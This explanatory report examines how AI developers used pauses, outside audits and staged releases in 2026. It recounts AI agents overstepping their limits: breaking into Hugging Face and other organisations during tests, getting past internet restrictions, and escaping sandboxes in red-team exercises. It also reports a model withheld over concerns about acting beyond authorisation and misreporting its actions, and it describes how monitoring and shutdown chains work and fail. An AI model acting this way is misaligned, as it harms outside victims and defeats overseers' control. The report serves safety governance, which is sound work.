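# Pauses, independent safety audits and staged releases by AI developers, and whether they constrain competitors

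## What pauses, audits and staged releases are

A *pause* is an AI developer's decision to stop or postpone training, internal use or release of a model for safety reasons. In an *independent audit*, people from outside the company examine a model or the developer's safety practices and report their own conclusions. A *staged release* gives access to a model in steps, from few users or functions to many, with a check before each step. Developers apply these measures mainly to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, used all three, in part because AI models under test had broken into other organisations' computers.

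OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, and Anthropic makes Claude. Their main American rivals are Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and xAI (Grok). The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, which publish many of their models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, and the release can't be reversed. The outside evaluators include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what frontier models can do and reviews developers' safety practices. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce.

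### From pretraining to general release

A frontier model goes through several stages before the public can use it, and not every safety measure can be used at every stage. OpenAI's Astra, which the company prepared for release in the summer of 2026, illustrates most of these stages.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. There is little behaviour to examine yet, so a pause is most useful before the run starts. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model until at least January. An auditor at this stage examines the company more than the model, including how well it secures its computers, what it plans to train and who has the power to stop a run. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We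 Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators should assess training pipelines and processes as well as completed models. Staged release does not apply yet because there is no model to release.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Some tasks involve running code or using tools, so the model acts on real computers before it is finished. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped RL training on its newest models for two weeks that summer while it hardened its research environments and widened its monitoring. At this stage, an auditor can test a saved version of the model or check whether the sandbox, the environment where the model runs code, is properly sealed off.

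Internal deployment, the developer's use of a model in its own work, can start long before any customer sees the model. Staff may use it to write code or to help with research on its successor. This is the easiest stage for outsiders to miss because no public event marks its start. A developer can still require checks before it begins. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the published account of the model's tests, covers an assessment of alignment (how far a model behaves as its makers intend) before internal deployment. A company can also widen access among its own employees in steps. OpenAI restricted work with Astra after internal use had begun. On 6 August 2026, the company concluded that it could not rule out that the model had the most dangerous level of cyber ability. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated the next day, announced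 a pause of all internal activity with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

The first outside users get access next. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI planned to open the model's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, and then to users of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work. The plan staged access by function as well as by user, since a customer could receive Astra for ordinary work without those functions. OpenAI had staged a release as early as 2019, with GPT-2.

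General release makes a model available to any customer or member of the public. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer keeps some control and can restrict a function, withdraw the model, or tighten the misuse classifier, a separate system that detects and blocks harmful requests and answers. A developer that publishes the weights gives up this control, so its checks on an open-weight model can prevent harm only if they happen before publication.

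### Harm before release

A safety check just before general release is a sensible way to address misuse by outsiders, because someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack normally needs access to it first. But a model can also do damage while its developer is still training or testing it, and a pre-release check comes too late to prevent that.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar cases at three other developers. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test of its cyber abilities. Meta's Muse reached the internet, and then another company's systems, through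 a misconfiguration in a test run by Irregular, an outside security startup. The Meta case shows that independent audits can be hazardous too, and need containment.

In a later account, OpenAI says it believes, based on retrospective testing, that the safeguards it then had around the models customers used would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. This is the company's assessment of its own safeguards. If it is right, OpenAI had the necessary protection but applied it at the wrong stage. That fits with OpenAI's description of its monitoring, which had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier RL runs and had not covered every training run or other use of a model with tools.

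Theft is another danger before release, because someone can steal a model's trained parameters as soon as they exist, even if the developer never sells the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* accordingly defines systemic risk to include severe harm from a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment.

Release checks don't stop a developer from using a model it never releases to build a stronger one. At the extreme, this becomes recursive self-improvement, where AI systems produce more capable systems without human involvement. To address this, Anthropic waits 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Lotz describes this wait as experimental.

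### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Most large AI developers have written rules for when to pause, seek an audit or stage a release. These rules are set out in a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. A framework is built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger protection. OpenAI credits METR with first proposing such policies, under the name Responsible Scaling Policies, which Anthropic still uses for its own.

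OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three sorts of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It concerns severe harm only, by which OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each sort of ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity they come to this (a zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about):

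| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | With tools, develops zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention; or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal |
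| What OpenAI must do | Have High-standard security controls; have safeguards against misuse before external release; have safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal deployment | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard; keep the risk sufficiently low during development, whatever the plans for release |

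The main practical difference is that most duties at High apply when the model is about to reach many users, inside or outside the company, whereas at Critical they apply while the model is still being developed.

OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the scores with levels it has set in advance. It reports the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of senior staff, which can declare that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study by human experts. Test scores inform this judgement but do not determine it. Another report describes the safeguards and the remaining risk. The group then makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Under the framework, OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompting may later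 reveal greater capabilities.

Because a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, a developer that waits for proof will act late. This is why OpenAI tightened its controls on 7 August, when it could say only that it had not ruled out the Critical level. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of exploit development, but the problems might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. While working on them, Astra found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also escaped the sandbox of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra its first model at the Critical level.

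The same case shows how much discretion the framework leaves OpenAI. Read literally, the duty to halt ends once OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards, even if it has not built and tested them. A stricter general rule requires safeguards to sufficiently minimise risk during development, but the company judges what is sufficient. OpenAI also wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, when Astra was already under suspicion, it still described that revision as future work. In an early review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch considered the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor, particularly on misaligned models in internal use, but not much of a commitment, because it does not say how sure the company must be that a safeguard works. The events of 2026 support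 that criticism. OpenAI did slow down, and the framework gave it a reason to, but an outsider could not have worked out from the text how long the delay should last or what evidence should end it. The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards under certain conditions if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them.

### What restraint is for

People who ask whether a pause or an audit worked often have different aims in mind. The measure may be meant to find faults in a model or in the company that built it, to buy time for defences, or to slow the whole field so that safety research and public institutions can catch up. If it achieves one of these aims, that is poor evidence that it achieves another.

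METR's review of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is a good example of an independent audit. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, researchers examined internal data, interviewed staff and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, much of it thanks to AI itself. The audit was effective at gathering information but did not by itself slow AI development.

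Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview to buy time. It feared that criminals would use the next generation of models to attack the software behind banks, hospitals and power grids. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes the hope that developers, software makers and governments would find and patch the flaws before users of those later models could find them. How much time a limited release buys depends on when another developer releases a model of similar ability, and the time helps only if defenders patch the flaws. The plan could succeed completely without Anthropic slowing its research or the training of its next model.

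Anthropic used the extra weeks from delaying pretraining to move technical staff to safety and security projects and to set up computers that better protect its model weights, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* adds Amodei's claim that the company found and removed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. These changes improve Anthropic's own defences even if no other company changes course. The delay looks much less effective at slowing other developers. WPXI reports that Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. That is a reason to think the delay is a substantial setback for Anthropic, but it gives no reason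 to think that a rival will train more slowly.

Amodei ties the third aim to coordination. In his September essay, he estimated that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of serious failure, if developers spent that time on alignment. No single company has offered a delay nearly that long. He rejects halting development altogether, which he distinguishes from pacing, or taking adequate time to align and safeguard each model.

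### From a voluntary act to a law

A developer may hold back by choice, because it has publicly said it will, because it has agreed to with others, or because a law requires it. These cases differ in who can change the rule and what happens to a company that ignores it.

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with access close to that of an employee. If a developer grants this access voluntarily, without a public commitment, it can withdraw the access the next day. In September 2026 Anthropic published a promise to give a team of evaluators ongoing access. Breaking a published promise does some damage to a company's reputation, but the company also interprets the promise itself. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits both Anthropic and OpenAI with making this commitment and doing useful things under it, but argues that the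 evaluators have not received fully employee-like access, because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

Anthropic and several other top developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump that same month. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), it advocates steps similar to embedded evaluation across the industry. A joint accord can ease a developer's fear of being the only one to hold back, since its rivals have signed too. But Scripps News describes this one as a commitment by the companies to police themselves, so a signatory that falls short faces little beyond embarrassment. In his November essay, Amodei asks for the remaining step, which is legislation with five elements, including embedded evaluators.

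A law binds even developers that never volunteered, but only to what it requires. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei names American state laws that Anthropic supported: SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. These are transparency laws. Their approach is to have developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical safety incidents. Amodei proposes going further, with mandatory testing by a qualified third party and a government power to block a model's release, modeled on aviation regulation.

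Developers may also put their voluntary promises and their legal duties in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices correspond to California's law and to the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider internal practice, some of which exceeds legal requirements. Anthropic has a similar pair, and thezvi reads it as one submission for the law and another "for real". Anyone who wants to hold a developer to a commitment therefore needs to know which document contains it, because the company can rewrite a voluntary policy without breaking any law that does not refer to that policy.

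## How to pause training or a release, and when to restart

A developer that wants to pause has to decide what triggers the pause, what stops, who gives the order, and what evidence permits a restart. The table compares the main pauses of 2026 on these points. It leaves out an earlier step, OpenAI's limits on a long-horizon model (one that works on a task for long stretches without help), which the company disclosed in July.

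| Case | Trigger | What stopped | Who decided | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face break-in, and early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity | RL on the newest models meant for deployment, for two weeks; the largest planned RL run, until 28 August; Astra work that fell short of new security rules | OpenAI | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment from smaller ones |
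| OpenAI, September | A model in training got around the limits on its internet access | All training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models, until 1 October | Staff stopped the first run, and OpenAI then stopped the rest | A confirmed repair, and further attempts to break the containment |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short of OpenAI's safety standards | Release | OpenAI | Meeting those standards; no pass mark known |
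| Anthropic, summer | Claude had broken into three organisations during evaluations | External cyber evaluations, and RL in the riskier environments | Anthropic | None known |
| Anthropic, pretraining | No incident; the company wanted better security and alignment first | Pretraining of the next model, from November to January at the earliest | Anthropic | Anthropic's satisfaction with its safety progress |
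| Anthropic, releases | Concern that safeguards were falling behind capabilities | General release of new frontier models | Anthropic | Better detection of misuse |
| Anthropic, 14-day wait | The end of training for any model that advances the frontier | Use of that model in research on improving later models | Anthropic, by standing rule | The passing of 14 days |

In every case the company that paused also decided when the pause could end.

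### What triggers a pause

The break-in at Hugging Face was one of two triggers for the August halt. OpenAI's models also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated independently and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. An incident can't trigger a pause until somebody notices it, and OpenAI made its discovery a week after the attack ended.

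OpenAI tried to shorten that interval in August. It describes a chain of monitors that starts with detectors inspecting the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. The detectors pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the whole sequence of actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert points to a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule is useful because it makes pausing the default when staff are unsure.

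A test result can trigger a pause before any harm occurs. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The concerns were whether the model did only what it was authorised to do and accurately reported what it had done. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, says accurate reporting includes telling the user about actions the model could not complete. He supports the decision but adds that the published information does not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford says in the same piece that such triggers are limited because tests can't reveal everything a model might do in a new situation.

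No such event prompted Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from Amodei's November essay, in which he writes that the company had decided the next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. A precautionary pause can come earlier than other pauses, before there is a dangerous model to contain or steal. But nothing outside the company determines when one is due, so an outsider would have had no grounds for complaint if Anthropic had started pretraining on schedule.

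A developer should write down what triggered a pause, because the trigger determines what has to change before work resumes. Accounts of what triggered OpenAI's September pause differ. The headline of KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connects it to agents that had probed government websites. OpenAI's own report, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, cites a 20 September incident in which an agent got past the restrictions on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. Closing the gap in those restrictions would fully fix the 20 September incident, considered purely as a containment failure, but it would do much less about a model's tendency to probe systems it has not been asked to touch.

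### What stops

OpenAI's "two-week pause" in August was really several halts of different lengths. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored code execution in a more restricted form fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one by one, allowing some to resume and requiring changes to others. It paused RL for two weeks on the latest models meant for deployment. OpenAI delayed its largest planned RL run longer, until 28 August according to *Path to Astra*, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. It used some of those smaller runs to gather the evidence of alignment it wanted before starting the large one. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads had still not resumed.

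The September halt was broader. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model that has already been trained. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, points out that ChatGPT and the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models both kept running, so customers noticed nothing. Keeping the released models running was reasonable if the danger lies in the research environment, because those models had finished their safety training and ran behind safeguards that the research models lacked.

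Even a pause that broad needs exceptions. OpenAI's conditions for restarting included more red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses), and the company used its strongest models as the attackers. It therefore had to run capable models with tools, the very activity it had paused. That isn't dishonest, but a pause notice should list the exceptions and the conditions under which they run. Safety research is the other obvious candidate for an exception. In August OpenAI moved its safety and alignment workloads into the new secure environments first, so that other work would not delay the research most relevant to ending the pause.

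A pause is harder to get around if it is defined by level of capability and type of activity. If a company pauses one model by name, a team can carry on with a sibling version that is just as capable. OpenAI's August monitoring rule is defined by capability and activity, covering all RL training and evaluations with tools for models "of Sol capability or higher" (Sol is an earlier OpenAI model). Defining a pause this way requires someone to measure the capability of unfinished models, and there will be disputes about models near the threshold.

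### Who gives the order

A developer needs one person who can stop a single run within minutes and a more senior group that can stop a whole class of work for weeks. In September the faster arrangement failed at OpenAI. Monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes of the incident, and reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报. The run should then have stopped automatically. Business Standard reports that it did not, which left staff confused about whether it should have. The newspaper also reports that the run was stopped manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The August rule allowed 30 minutes for the most serious alerts. If this was one of them, the stop took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

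The detectors had worked, so the failure came between the alert and the order to stop. A developer can reduce that risk with little effort by writing down which alerts require the person on duty to act without asking anyone, and by rehearsing the stop on a live run, because an untested automatic stop may fail.

After staff stopped the first run, OpenAI decided to halt the rest. Senior people should make that kind of decision because it has large commercial consequences. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, sets out the arrangement that followed these events. A model needs a safety review to move from research to internal deployment, and another to move from there to external deployment. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The word "may" means that the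 advisory group might not see a particular restart.

Many people should be able to stop a run, but few should be able to restart it, because a mistaken stop wastes some computing time, whereas a mistaken restart brings back whatever danger the pause was meant to remove. The person who signs the restart should not also be responsible for the release schedule. OpenAI and Anthropic may well follow a rule like this internally, but neither has said publicly who signed. Barez argues in the Science Media Centre collection that decisions like the one on GPT-6.1 Astra should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process, and that outsiders need some way to find out how the company reached them. In the same collection, Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield goes further, arguing that slowing down is beside the point and that governments should set enforceable boundaries.

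### How OpenAI's September pause ended

OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. It said the pause had lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That would put the start on 20 September, the day of the incident. But OpenAI first stopped only the affected run and decided on the wider halt afterwards, so the wider halt was probably somewhat shorter. The public learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

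The company's test, stated in advance, was to confirm that the gap was closed and carry out more red-teaming. For the red-teaming, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from the restricted research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its own services, which let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and told the makers of the affected software. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so the work also benefited people with no connection to OpenAI.

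These findings make the test more credible, because a company that wanted a formality would probably not have chosen a test that exposed its own failures, or published those failures. But OpenAI's conclusion is narrow. The Tribune reports that the company found no way onto the internet that its agents could use both easily and without its monitors noticing. Agents might still get online by routes that take some effort, or by routes that monitors would notice. In the second case, containment depends on stopping the agents after an alert, and that step failed in September. OpenAI says it improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before restarting.

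OpenAI also restarted training under different conditions. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that frontier models now train on a stored collection of web pages, without access to the live internet. In September, the agent that caused the pause was also supposed to be offline and working from a stored copy of the web, and OpenAI's safety argument for that run assumed that it could not get out. The main difference now is that more barriers enforce that assumption. OpenAI lists sandboxes, virtual machines that separate the work from the underlying computer, and network boundaries that cut off the entire cluster. The company intends to keep this arrangement until better safeguards justify wider access, but Engadget notes that it did not explain what those safeguards would look like. Restoring wider access would be a second restart, and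 OpenAI has published no test for when that should happen.

OpenAI did not resume training the model involved in the incident. The training had correctly penalised the behaviour, but the model did it anyway, and repairing the network would not have explained why. The company planned a new run with additional measures to keep the model to its task, 北京商报 reports. Barez's comments on GPT-6.1 Astra also apply here: training a model to do better on the test that exposed a problem may leave the cause in place, so a developer needs evidence that the improvement holds elsewhere. Sometimes the evidence justifies only a restart from an earlier point, even though this costs more than continuing from where the run stopped.

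No published account shows that an outsider checked the October restart. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that works on AI safety, examined OpenAI's monitoring that year and found several vulnerabilities, but they did so before the September incident. Their pilot review ran from 21 July to 11 August and assessed the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July and before, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators published their findings on 22 October and had not verified the fixes that OpenAI told them it had made. The review was not a check on the August restart either, since it did not assess the safeguards that OpenAI put in place to justify that one. On 2 November, a month after frontier training had resumed, OpenAI announced that researchers from a security firm, Cathedral Systems, would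 help to challenge its defences.

The September report contains a method worth copying. OpenAI had written down two assumptions that the run's safety depended on: the model could not reach the live internet, and monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. When the model got out, the company could see that the first assumption had failed and the second had held. Written arguments like this are a step towards what other industries call a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, during the pause, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier RL run continues. It treats full safety cases as a goal, and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings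 behaviour nobody predicted. By 18 November OpenAI was counting safety cases among the processes it had introduced. Safety cases would improve on the August restart, for which OpenAI had named the kinds of evidence it wanted but not how much would be enough.

### What Anthropic paused

Anthropic's summer measures resemble OpenAI's. After finding that Claude had broken into outside systems during evaluations, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It also moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams, according to 北京商报. Halting the evaluations removed a source of danger, but evaluations are also how a company learns what its model can do, so a long halt would leave it training a model whose abilities it understood less and less.

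The measures in Amodei's November essay are more varied. Anthropic will delay pretraining further if it is dissatisfied with its safety progress by January, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News. This promise has some value because it makes January the earliest possible start date. But Anthropic has not published the level that either of its main aims, better protection of the model weights and better alignment, must reach. If pretraining begins in January, outsiders will know that Anthropic was satisfied with its progress but will have little way to judge whether that progress was sufficient.

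The pause on general releases is harder to interpret. Scripps News reports both that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and that it had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable, its two most advanced lines. Version 5.2 of both reportedly came out on 9 November, three weeks before the essay.

Anthropic may treat 5.2 as an update to models it had already released and apply the pause only to new frontier models. This is more likely than Anthropic having imposed the pause only after 9 November, because Amodei's complaint of "costly delays" in launching models inside the company and to customers suggests that the policy had been in force for some time. The two statements would then be consistent, but the pause would cover less than it first appears to. Anthropic decides what counts as an update, and a series of updates can add up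 to as large an advance as a new model. To judge whether the pause held anything back, one would need to know which model Anthropic would otherwise have released and how much more it could do than 5.2.

The condition for lifting the release pause is better detection of misuse. This suits a pause at the release stage because, once a model is generally available, the developer depends on its misuse classifiers and account monitoring to stop people using it for attacks. If Anthropic names a target, an outsider could also test whether the condition has been met by sending harmful requests and counting how many get through.

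The 14-day wait is the only measure in the table with a fixed length. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei presents it as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A flawed model could pass its flaws on to its successor, or speed up the next round of research before anyone understood it. The wait gives staff two weeks to examine the model first. The rule restricts only research on the capabilities of later models, so Anthropic could presumably still use the new model for safety research or ordinary product work during that time.

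The success of the 14-day wait depends on two definitions. Someone at Anthropic must decide whether a model advances the frontier, and a model that falls just short has no wait. Someone must also decide when training has ended, which can be unclear because developers often return to a model for further rounds of RL. The fixed length makes compliance easier to check, since a checker needs only two dates. But the wait ends after 14 days whatever the tests have found, unless another rule keeps the model out of use.

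### What a delay costs

Two published trends allow a rough estimate of how much capability a developer gives up by delaying. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmark results into one Capabilities Index. It estimated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model succeeds at half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that this length doubles roughly every four months.

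For a delay of *d* days, the loss on Epoch's index is 15 × *d*/365 points. On the trend, task length doubles about every four months (122 days), so it would grow by a factor of 2 raised to the power *d*/122 during the delay. A six-week (42-day) delay gives a loss of 1.7 points and a factor of 1.27, so a developer on the trend would go from ten-hour tasks to 12.7-hour tasks in that time. The table also includes the 14-day wait and the 60 and 90 days that Amodei proposes as a legal waiting period.

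| Delay | Points on Epoch's index | Growth in task length forgone |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.6 | × 1.08 |
| 6 weeks | 1.7 | × 1.27 |
| 60 days | 2.5 | × 1.41 |
| 90 days | 3.7 | × 1.67 |

These figures assume that all progress stops for the whole period, which did not happen in any of the 2026 cases. During a delay in pretraining, researchers can still run small experiments, improve the design of the next model and apply more RL to the models they have. New chips may also arrive. The postponed run then starts with better methods than it would have used in November, which recovers some of the lost progress. If a share *r* of normal progress continues, the effective delay is *d* × (1 − *r*). If half continues, Anthropic's six-week delay is effectively three weeks, which corresponds to 0.9 points and a factor of 1.13. The true share is unknown, and it falls when a company moves technical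 staff from capability research to safety, as Anthropic has done.

By the same reasoning, the 14-day wait delays research very little. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the wait, but use the previous model for two weeks longer. Suppose the new model would let them work *s* times as fast as the old one. In 14 days with the old model they do what would have taken 14/*s* days with the new one, so the wait sets them back 14 × (1 − 1/*s*) days. If the new model makes research 25% faster, the delay is 2.8 days, or about a tenth of a point on Epoch's index. Even if it doubled the speed of research, the delay would be a week. The delay recurs with each model that advances the frontier, and it grows as models contribute more to research, which is also when the wait would matter most.

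For a company in OpenAI's position, the safeguards it adopts during a pause may slow it more than the pause does, because they continue after work resumes. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors, with large variation between workloads. On a cluster of fixed size, the monitored workloads would lose about 17% of their capacity over a year, compared with about 4% from a complete two-week halt. OpenAI also reports that rebuilding its environments came at great cost and delayed frontier research.

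Investors did not appear to mind Anthropic's delay. The company's shares rose by $14.57 on 30 November, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45, according to the Associated Press. But large movements were normal for the shares, which had been trading only since 19 November. Scripps News reports that the company's value had fallen from $2 trillion on the first day to around $1.3 trillion. A sell-off in AI shares had also recently unsettled the wider market. The essay contained several announcements, including proposals for legislation that would bind Anthropic's rivals, and nobody can separate investors' reactions to each. At most, the rise is mild evidence that shareholders did not regard a six-week delay as a disaster. They may have agreed with the arithmetic above and thought the delay small.

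### Signs of a hollow pause

On the day of the announcement, a LessWrong commenter named Archimedes asked whether Anthropic's delay was safety-washing. Archimedes suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining some models and would spend the delay on the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Other commenters under StanislavKrym's post disagreed. RogerDearnaley pointed out that Anthropic had moved researchers to safety work, which is a real expense. Jacob Young thought that a whistleblower would come forward if the company were using such a public statement as cover.

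The point about staff is stronger than the one about whistleblowers. In the case Archimedes describes, nobody has lied, so a whistleblower would have nothing to expose. Pretraining does start in January, and the company gives up little by the delay. To rule this out, outsiders need to know when the run would have started without the pause. Anthropic announced the delay on 30 November, on or after the original start date, so outsiders have only the company's word for that date. A developer that wants people to believe in its next pause could give its training schedule to an evaluator beforehand.

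Narrow scope is the easiest sign of a hollow pause to look for. OpenAI's August halt covered RL on models meant for deployment, while smaller training and evaluations continued, so someone who read only the headlines could have thought the company had stopped training. This did not make the pause hollow, because OpenAI also held back its largest run and openly described the pause's limits. What matters is whether a pause stops the activity that caused the alarm. The August halts stopped much of it, because they covered research workloads that could execute code or reach the internet.

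A pause with no restart test is worse, because it can end for any reason, including impatience. OpenAI's September halt is the best of the 2026 cases on this point, because the company named its conditions during the pause and later published its findings. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a much weaker case. On 18 November OpenAI was still citing it as an example of holding a model back for more time to meet its standards, but did not indicate what score or behaviour would allow a release.

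Continued internal use is the hardest sign to detect and may matter most. If staff still use a model that the company has withheld from customers, the public loses access but the developer keeps most of the advantage. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra from release did not in itself prevent this. Anthropic reportedly also delayed launching models internally, which is some evidence that its restraint went further, although the report comes from Amodei. Checking it would require internal company records showing which models ran, on which tasks, and how much computing power they used before and during the pause.

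A pause notice that dealt with these problems could fit on a page. It would give the date the work would otherwise have gone ahead, the capability level and activities the pause covers, and every exception, including internal use. It would also name the test for restarting, the person who will judge the result, and the outsider who will see the evidence before work resumes.

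## How to arrange an independent safety audit

Before an independent audit starts, the developer and the auditor have to agree on what the auditor will examine, how much access it will get, who selects and pays it, how long the audit will last, who may publish the results, and whether a bad finding can stop the developer from proceeding. The developer has the stronger position in these negotiations because it owns everything the auditor needs to see. Evaluators have no uniform set of rules and face an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

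### What to examine

The most familiar kind of audit tests the model itself. In June, METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a standard suite of software tasks before its release. A standard suite makes it easier to compare models from different developers, and the auditor needs to know little about the company. But the tests measure only the model, and the harm it can do also depends on who can use it and what would stop them from misusing it.

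An auditor can instead attack the safeguards around a model. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses. Findings like these give the developer something to repair, and are hard to dispute because an attack either works or doesn't. A failed attack is less informative, since a better attacker might have succeeded.

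Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which set out how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. Reviewing such a report is fairly cheap, and the report commits the company to claims that others can check. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that deals with AI automating research. It published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions, with an appendix on the differences. However, the reviewer starts from the company's list of risks and depends on the company for much of the evidence. The February report relied heavily on internal test suites, monitoring and a staff survey, which Anthropic only summarised for readers. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying material.

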